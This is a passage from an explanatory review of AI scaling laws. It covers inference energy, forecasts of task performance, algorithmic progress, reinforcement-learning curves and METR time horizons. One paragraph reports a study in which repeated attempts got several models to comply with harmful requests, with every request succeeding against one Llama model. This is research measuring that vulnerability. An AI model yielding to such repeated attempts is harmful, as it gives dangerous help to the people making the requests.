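The data terms are in gigabytes, and c, α, β and p are coefficients fitted to measurements. Niu and colleagues tested the formula with three models on two generations of Nvidia chips. In 374 runs not used for fitting, the average energy for each workload was within 3.73 percent of the prediction. However, they fit new coefficients for each model and chip, and they supply the measured time per token as an input. The formula therefore keeps the same form across these models, but it doesn't predict how much energy a model of a new size will use.

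### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models group many of their parameters into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few experts. All the parameters take up memory, but only the active ones, those used for a given token, add arithmetic. The exponent relating inference energy to model size can therefore be very different depending on whether size means total or active parameters, just as the exponent for a brain's energy use depends on whether size means neuron count or volume.

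| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion |

From the first model to the last, active parameters grow 11-fold and total parameters 22-fold. If energy per token were exactly proportional to active parameters (an exponent of 1), its exponent against total parameters would be 0.78. That is close to Kleiber's 3/4, but it would reflect only the designers' decision to activate a smaller share of the larger model. The exponent against total parameters would be 0.93 between the two Qwen models and 0.50 between the larger Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3.

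Inference energy doesn't exactly follow either the active or the total parameter count, because memory traffic also depends on how many requests the chip is serving. OLMoE, an open model with about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token. For a single request, the chip reads an eighth of the experts per token. With 16 requests, if each token's 8 experts were picked at random, the chip would read about 88 percent of the experts, but the energy used to read them could be spread over 16 tokens.

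Vellaisamy and colleagues compared OLMoE with two dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The table shows energy per output token on an H200 for 10-token answers, including the energy used to read the prompt.

| Workload | Llama, 1 billion | OLMoE, 1 billion active of 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 512-token prompt | 2.4 J | 22.5 J | 6.0 J |
| 16 requests, 512-token prompts | 0.4 J | 1.8 J | 1.6 J |
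| 16 requests, 2,048-token prompts | 2.2 J | 3.4 J | 7.6 J |

When processing one short request, OLMoE used nine times as much energy as the dense model with a similar number of active parameters, and almost four times as much as the dense model with more total parameters than OLMoE. Its energy use fell between theirs only in the heaviest workload. Choosing experts takes extra work, and the separate calculations for each expert are too small to use the chip fully. Some of the extra energy use comes from the software, which ran the experts' calculations one after another.

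The penalty was smaller in Wang and colleagues' tests, which used more efficient software. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about a tenth as many active parameters as the dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but it generated tokens only 2.4 times as fast. Choosing experts and related steps took 19 to 28 percent of its decoding time.

### The energy cost of long reasoning

Energy per query also depends on how many tokens the model writes. Models that reason at length before answering may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues in *Joule*, estimates that an ordinary query to a large, efficiently run model uses a median of 0.31 watt-hours, or about 1,100 J. The middle half of the estimates runs from 0.16 to 0.60 watt-hours.

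Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning, or carrying out a task in many steps as an agent, raises the energy used per query more than tenfold, because the model writes more tokens and the longer contexts leave room for fewer requests on each chip. If a tenth of all queries used 11 times as much energy as the rest, total energy would double, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. They also expect better models, software and chips to cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20, which could offset much of the increase.

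A small model that reasons at length can use more energy than a large one that answers directly. Wang and colleagues' linear formula gives about 840 J for a 14-billion-parameter model to write 256 tokens, and 115 J for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model writes 20 times as many tokens, it needs about 2,300 J. This estimate is probably too low, because energy per token rises as the text gets longer.

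Biologists avoid a similar problem by measuring animals at rest. A model has no resting rate that predicts its energy use per query, and the number of tokens processed can change much faster than model size. Niu and colleagues cite Google's report that its products processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. If energy per token had stayed constant, energy use would have risen almost sevenfold without any change in model size.

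### Metabolic theory applied to computer chips

The supply-network theory of metabolism attributes Kleiber's exponent to the resources needed to distribute blood. The wires in computer chips also form branching networks. The computer scientists Melanie Moses and Stephanie Forrest have worked with biologists, including James Brown, to see whether the theory applies to chips too.

*Scaling theory for information networks* (Moses, Forrest and colleagues, 2008) begins with the clock tree, the wiring that carries a timing signal from one source to every part of a chip. In its simplest form, it closely resembles the idealized blood vessels of metabolic scaling theory. Wires get shorter and narrower at each branching, and their combined width stays the same. On a flat chip, the theory predicts that wire area grows as the number of endpoints to the power 3/2, compared with 4/3 for the volume of blood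 in a three-dimensional body. But the power use of whole chips departed systematically from predictions taken directly from the theory. Most of a chip's signals travel between nearby components and never pass through a central point such as the heart.

Engineers can also get around the constraint in ways that animals can't. *Beyond Biology* (Moses and Forrest, 2012) describes two. Amplifiers along a wire can restore a fading signal, so long wires don't have to be wide, whereas an artery can't create more blood partway along. An animal also can't let its blood vessels take up an ever larger share of its body, but chip designers can stack extra layers of wire above the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. This maintains the chip's speed but uses more power.

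Moses, Bezerra and colleagues (2016), in *Energy and time determine scaling in biological and computer designs*, then revised the theory. They assumed that both evolution and engineering minimize energy multiplied by time. For a chip with N transistors, the argument runs as follows:

1. The chip's area stays the same, so more transistors fit only if each one is smaller. The width of a transistor shrinks as N^(−1/2).
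2. Most wires connect neighbors, so their typical length also shrinks as N^(−1/2).
3. The energy needed to send a signal is proportional to the length of the wire. With N transistors, total energy grows roughly as N × N^(−1/2), or N^(1/2).
4. Wires get thinner as they get shorter, which keeps the time to deliver a signal constant. Power, which is energy divided by time, therefore also grows as N^(1/2).

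The measured exponent was 0.495 (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.53) for 523 processors spanning about six orders of magnitude in transistor count. This is very close to the revised theory's prediction, but the processors appear to be the same ones that Moses and colleagues analyzed in 2008, when the original theory failed, so they are not an independent test of the revision.

The exponent of 1/2 also reflects four decades of miniaturization, because chips with more transistors were mostly newer chips with smaller transistors. Mammals of different sizes, by contrast, have cells of about the same size. Running a larger model on the same generation of chips is more like comparing a larger mammal with a smaller one, because the extra parameters need extra memory of the same kind. If transistors kept their size in Moses and colleagues' model, step 1 would no longer apply, and energy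 would grow at least in proportion to N.

AI inference therefore doesn't face the constraint that the theory places on animals. A data center has no equivalent of the heart, which all the blood must flow through, and a larger model can run on more chips, each with its own memory and power supply. Connecting those chips takes time and energy, which raises the energy per parameter as models grow. In the theory, the blood-vessel network has the opposite effect, lowering the energy per gram in larger animals.

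## From loss to performance on tasks

A developer who can forecast a model's loss still doesn't know whether the model will write working code or solve a math problem. Loss is an average over every token in a text, whereas success at a task may depend on only a few tokens. Many tests also give no credit for nearly correct answers. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while the score on a task stays flat, jumps or drops.

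### Twenty correct tokens in a row

Suppose a task requires a 20-token answer with every token correct, and the model's loss on those tokens halves with every tenfold increase in size. A loss of L means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L). If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are correct is that probability to the 20th power, or e^(−20L).

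| Relative size | Loss per token | Tokens correct | Wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 11.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero. Someone who had tested only those two would see no progress, although the number of wrong tokens had fallen by 40 percent. Two more tenfold increases in size would raise the score to 14.

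The negative logarithm of the success rate is 20L, so it follows a power law with the same exponent as the loss. A forecaster who knew the small models' success rates precisely could therefore plot this negative logarithm against size on logarithmic axes and extend the straight line. But those rates are hard to measure, because the second-smallest model succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts and the smallest about once in nine million. Small errors in the loss also matter more after the conversion. If the loss at size 1,000 were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the success rate would be 9 percent instead of 14.

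### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made before it finished training GPT-4. The first was for the model's loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after training began, and the final loss came very close to it.

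The second forecast was for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The smaller models used for this forecast had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, the same quantity that gives a straight line in the example above. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

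Few published forecasts of task performance have been as demanding as OpenAI's for GPT-4, because the company committed to its predictions before it knew the results. But the method works only for problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once in many attempts, so it can't predict an ability that small models never show. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

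OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Performance had fallen as earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A line through the smaller models' results would have predicted a further decline. Researchers call a decline followed by a recovery U-shaped scaling.

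### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that no one could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU's exam questions, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

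Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Chinchilla also failed to beat chance. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later did so.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on whether researchers measure size by parameters or by training compute. Chinchilla, for example, did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but about the same training compute.

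In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the scoring. They used the same formula as the 20-token example. Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect, because a question counts as correct only if the right option has the highest probability. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 45 to 55 percent, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

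They tested this explanation in several ways:

- When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size.
- When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.
- In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score based on the probability of the right option.
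- They produced similar jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores. The formula assumes that errors in different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Even so, the arithmetic results are strong evidence that a sudden rise in a score doesn't require a sudden change in the model.

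Wei and colleagues had already called this account "at best an incomplete explanation." On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved as small models grew, while the scores stayed flat. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' account, but Wei and colleagues could not predict from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

The dispute is partly about two different questions: why abilities seem to appear suddenly, and whether task scores can be predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that much of the apparent suddenness comes from the choice of score. But for many purposes the all-or-nothing score matters most, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong token may not run. That score is still hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested,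 and later studies have found some jumps that remain under other scores.

### How often a simple trend fits

Emergent and inverse scaling might be rare exceptions. To find out, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several collections of text. For each task, they checked whether the results followed

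y = a·e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score on the task and x is the validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. If the formula holds, a plot of y against e^(cx) is a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to lower losses.

The formula closely fitted 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. This irregular scaling also occurred on well-known tests.

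The choice of validation text could reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both kinds of model followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. When they measured loss on code, the C4 models appeared far better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better with one validation text and C4 with the other. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so a model trained on C4 has to be better overall to reach the same loss on code.

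Trends also changed between research groups. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with 200 saved models from a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, covering 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Of the ten tasks the studies shared, three illustrate the differences:

| Task | Gadre's models | Magnusson's models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Clean trend |
| BoolQ | Visible trend | No trend |
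| MMLU | Upward | Upward, with different shape and noise |

Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA offered fewer answer choices. Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show the trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Lourie and colleagues left another task out of their analysis because an early version of the testing software listed wrong answers as correct.

The BoolQ result shows that the 39 percent doesn't depend on the tasks alone. A wider range of models might reveal trends in some of the other 28 tasks, and an S-shaped curve can describe some of the steep rises, though a curve that closely fits existing models may still forecast poorly. The study does show that forecasters can't assume a simple trend without checking for it in each task and setting.

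### When equal loss means equal ability

The strongest reply to Lourie and colleagues is that much of the irregularity comes from comparing models trained on different text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used over 6,000 saved models to study how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers to test questions. They found that a power law with a floor on each axis described the relation well:

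task loss − task floor = K · (general loss − general floor)^κ

K and κ are constants fitted for each kind of model. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different design, had little effect.

The table compares two of the training texts, using models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. Both columns show averages over several texts or tests.

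| Training text | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

All four models have nearly the same loss on general text. Switching designs changes the loss on correct answers by at most 0.16, while switching from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, to C4 raises it by 0.74 or more. On MMLU alone, the switch to C4 more than doubles the loss, from about 2.2 to about 5.2.

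In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) draw the stronger conclusion that a model's abilities depend only on its loss if the training data stay fixed. They checked this with two versions of the transformer on tasks easy enough for small models, including grade-school science questions. Both versions fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answer, not accuracy, so that conclusion goes beyond their results. Their Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, although its loss followed the curve. Even if two models with the same loss have the same ability, it may be impossible to predict what that ability will be. The correspondence is therefore more useful for choosing between model designs than for predicting what a larger model will do.

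Lourie, Cho and colleagues accept that the correspondence between loss and task performance breaks down when the training data change. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Developers usually change their data between generations of models, so long-range forecasts often can't assume that the data stay the same.

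### Better predictors

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns how scores change during training. They fitted it to 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network predicts accuracy over the last 80 percent of training from the model's accuracy during the first 20 percent and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text.

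Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped logistic curve that converts loss to accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve an advantage by supplying the true loss at every point. The table shows average errors in percentage points for five of the tests. The last column is the error from always guessing the average accuracy in the training data.

| Test | Neural network | Logistic curve | Guessing the average |
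|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.6 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| BoolQ | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

On MMLU, the logistic curve was barely better than guessing the average. The network's advantage was greatest on models unlike those in its training data, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a pure transformer. On these, the logistic curve and the broken scaling law that Caballero and colleagues had proposed both had errors around four times as large as on familiar kinds of model.

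The network's uncertainty estimates were also reasonable, since ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 77.6 percent. But the network needs data from the first fifth of a run to predict the rest, so it extrapolates only fivefold in compute and cannot help a developer decide whether to start the run. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, not on tasks such as writing code.

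van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal directly with small models that score near zero. They make each problem easier by giving the model help, for example by showing it part of a worked solution. With enough help, even small models get some answers right, and accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. They fit one formula to all the results:

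accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute, and H is the amount of help. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, A and B set the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a floor for models that almost never succeed. Help and compute are added inside σ, so more help has the same effect as more compute. Results with help therefore show how accuracy depends on compute, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

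They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Without help, models trained with less than 10^22 operations solved only 0.5 to 2 percent of the problems. To help them, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Fitted only to models trained with up to 10^20 operations, the formula predicted the largest model's accuracy of 25.9 percent to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-shaped curve was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

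Repeated training runs made the forecasts more accurate. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the original run at each level of compute, the average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

They also tested publicly released model families on competition mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, using simpler kinds of hints that require only a worked solution. Across these families and Delphi, forecasts using hints had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. In the most extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly all the competition problems. It solved 12 percent, and the forecast using hints was off by 3 points.

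These results support the view that ability often builds gradually before it appears in the score. However, the larger models already existed, so the predictions were not made in advance, as OpenAI's were. The main results also leave out families in which even the largest model scored zero, so they do not show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear.

### How far ahead forecasts reach

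The horizon in this table is the compute of the model being predicted divided by the largest compute used to make the prediction.

| Forecast | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code | 10,000-fold | Very close |
| GPT-4 on HumanEval, without the 15 hardest problems | 1,000-fold | Close for most groups |
| Delphi on GSM8K, with hints | 1,000-fold | Within 3 points |
| Delphi on GSM8K, ordinary curve | 1,000-fold | 13 points too low |
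| 66 classification tasks, neural network | 5-fold, within one run | 2 points off on average |

Task performance is most predictable when the training data and method stay the same and the smaller models already succeed at a measurable rate. Forecasts can then be accurate to within a few percentage points across a thousandfold increase in compute. If small models score near zero, giving them hints can make forecasts similarly accurate, but this works only for problems with worked solutions, and only one test supports it over so large a range. Nobody has shown that these methods can predict a reversal like the one on Hindsight Neglect before it begins.

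An error of a few points can also be large relative to the score. If a model solves a task 12 percent of the time, the median error of 4.3 points is more than a third of the true score. This matters most for rare but harmful behavior, which may occur far less than 1 percent of the time.

The public tests also involve models that are small by current standards. Delphi's largest model used about a sixth of the compute that went into Chinchilla in 2022, and it went through only pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later stages, such as training a model to follow instructions, can shift task scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same. An accurate forecast of a pretrained model's scores can therefore be wrong for the version that developers release.

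## Changes in training method and the pace of progress

The forecasts in the previous section extend a line fitted to models trained in the same way. Over several years, developers also change their training methods, and a better method can lower the line or make it steeper. A method that lowers only the coefficient saves the same share of compute at every scale, while one that raises the loss exponent saves a larger share at larger scales, so small experiments understate its benefit. Mitochondria may have similarly changed how steeply metabolic rate rises with size in single-celled organisms, as well as its overall level.

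### Methods that help more at larger scale

Suppose the reducible loss falls as a₁·C^(−b₁) under an old method and as a₂·C^(−b₂) under a new one, where C is training compute. To match a model trained with the new method on compute C, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

(a₁/a₂)^(1/b₁) · C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the factor is constant. If b₂ is larger than b₁, the factor grows as a power of compute.

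In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for both kinds of improvement. They compared transformers with LSTMs, which many language models used before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. With the loss floor set at 1.9, the reducible loss fell as 86.2·C^(−0.093) for transformers and 39.7·C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. The table applies the formula to these fits. Its last column shows mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a constant twofold gain.

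| Transformer's compute | Extra compute an LSTM needs | Gain from mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 operations | 15-fold | 2-fold |
| 10^19 operations | 220-fold | 2-fold |
| 10^22 operations | 3,200-fold | 2-fold |

Most of the other improvements tested, such as new activation functions and learning-rate schedules, each saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM at small scale, but a model with all of them achieved a 7.9-fold improvement.

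When Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements to transformers since 2017, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, and they concluded that the improvements affect only the coefficient. The difference may still matter over a long extrapolation. Taken literally, it nearly doubles the value of the four improvements over six orders of magnitude.

The switch from Kaplan's allocation of compute to Chinchilla's is unusual because its benefit grows with scale without a simple change of exponent. The two rules lead to similar models at around 10^18 operations and diverge at larger scales. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the switch reduces the compute needed by 7 percent at 10^18 operations, by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and by a factor of about 46 at 10^25. However, the formula uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which came from a faulty fit. With the corrected constants,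 the factor at 1.3 × 10^22 is about 2.4.

These results help explain why improvements measured at small scale account for so little of the estimated past progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they had not tested. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move to transformers and the change in allocation together made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

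The large figure depends on a long extrapolation. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations to train, almost five orders of magnitude less than the compute in the estimate. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The vocabulary table also holds nearly all the parameters of the smallest transformers and over two-fifths of the largest one's. Pearce and Song found that Kaplan got a misleading allocation exponent by using small models of this kind, so the gap between transformers and LSTMs may also change at larger sizes. There is good evidence that transformers gain more with scale, but the size of the gain in 2023 is uncertain.

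If gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but the same models show no improvement over ordinary transformers beyond an initial factor of two. Developers with less compute also benefit less from the same discovery, and a researcher who can only test small models might discard a method that would work best at large scale.

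### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this stage used 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

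The share of problems a model solves can't exceed 100 percent, so Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When C is far above C_mid, the remaining gap A − R shrinks roughly as C^(−B), so the formula resembles the one for pretraining loss, with a ceiling in place of a floor.

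A method with a low ceiling can look better in a short test. In this invented example, both methods start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have B = 1.

| Compute | Ceiling 0.5, C_mid 500 | Ceiling 0.6, C_mid 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in real training methods. Most of the design choices they tested changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

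The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total and measured pass rates on 1,000 math problems held out from training. In the longest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate up to 45,000. These forecasts extended to only two to three times the compute used in the fit, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 times for OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4.

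Different curves are hard to tell apart over such a short distance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with a simpler one in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both had an average R² above 0.99. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. In the invented example, a line that matches the slope of the second method's curve at its midpoint (2,000) is within 0.01 of the curve at 4,000. At 100,000, the line gives 0.79, far above the ceiling.

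Each curve also applies to only one model and one set of training problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A ceiling measured on one model therefore does not limit what the method can achieve with a better one.

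### Repeated attempts at a problem

Developers can also use more compute after training by letting a model try a problem many times, though energy use rises with the number of tokens. One success is enough if correct answers can be recognized. Researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law, a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain why.

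The power law is surprising because no individual problem follows one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of failure, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. At p = 0.5, it is 0.2 percent after nine attempts and negligible after 99.

Suppose that a test contains problems of every difficulty, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10 percent after nine attempts and 1 percent after 99. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the remaining failures come from a shrinking group of problems that it almost never solves. The average therefore falls as a power law with an exponent of about 1, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

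Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general rule that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, for very small p, the number of problems with success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions. A smaller b means more very hard problems. Halving the remaining failures takes about twice as many attempts when b = 1 and ten times as many when b = 0.3.

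They checked this on Pythia models attempting 128 math problems and on attempts to make four commercial and open models comply with 159 harmful requests. Failures on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts. The average followed a power law for every model except the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where it fell faster. Every harmful request succeeded against that model within the allowed number of attempts, so no very hard requests slowed the average's decline.

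The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the test. Adding harder problems to the test would change the exponent even if the model stayed the same. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the average failure rate levels off above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast the exponent more accurately by estimating the spread of difficulties than by fitting a line to the average failure rate. On artificial data, this reduced the relative error about tenfold. But no method can measure the success rate on a problem that the model has never solved, so the forecast still depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the hardest problems.

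### The METR time horizon

Because developers change model size, data, reinforcement learning and inference at once, many forecasters plot ability against date instead of compute. These trends are rates per year, not exponents in size. If a quantity y doubles every T months, then after t months y = y₀·2^(t/T), which is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

Converting a rate of progress into an apparent exponent requires an assumption about how fast compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. An ability that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which would correspond to an exponent of 0.84 in compute. Doubling every 3.6 months would correspond to an exponent of 1.64. Both exponents include all gains from better methods, so neither describes what would happen if a developer only trained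 a larger model.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR estimates the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. It applies mostly to self-contained software tasks that a program can score, and the human experts don't have the background knowledge of someone already working on a project.

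In March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The longest was about an hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tests, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. For METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much harder tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

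| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| From 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| From 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 report, harder tasks | about 110 days | 10-fold |

If horizons had doubled every seven months, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026, since 20 months is 2.9 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours, almost four times as long.

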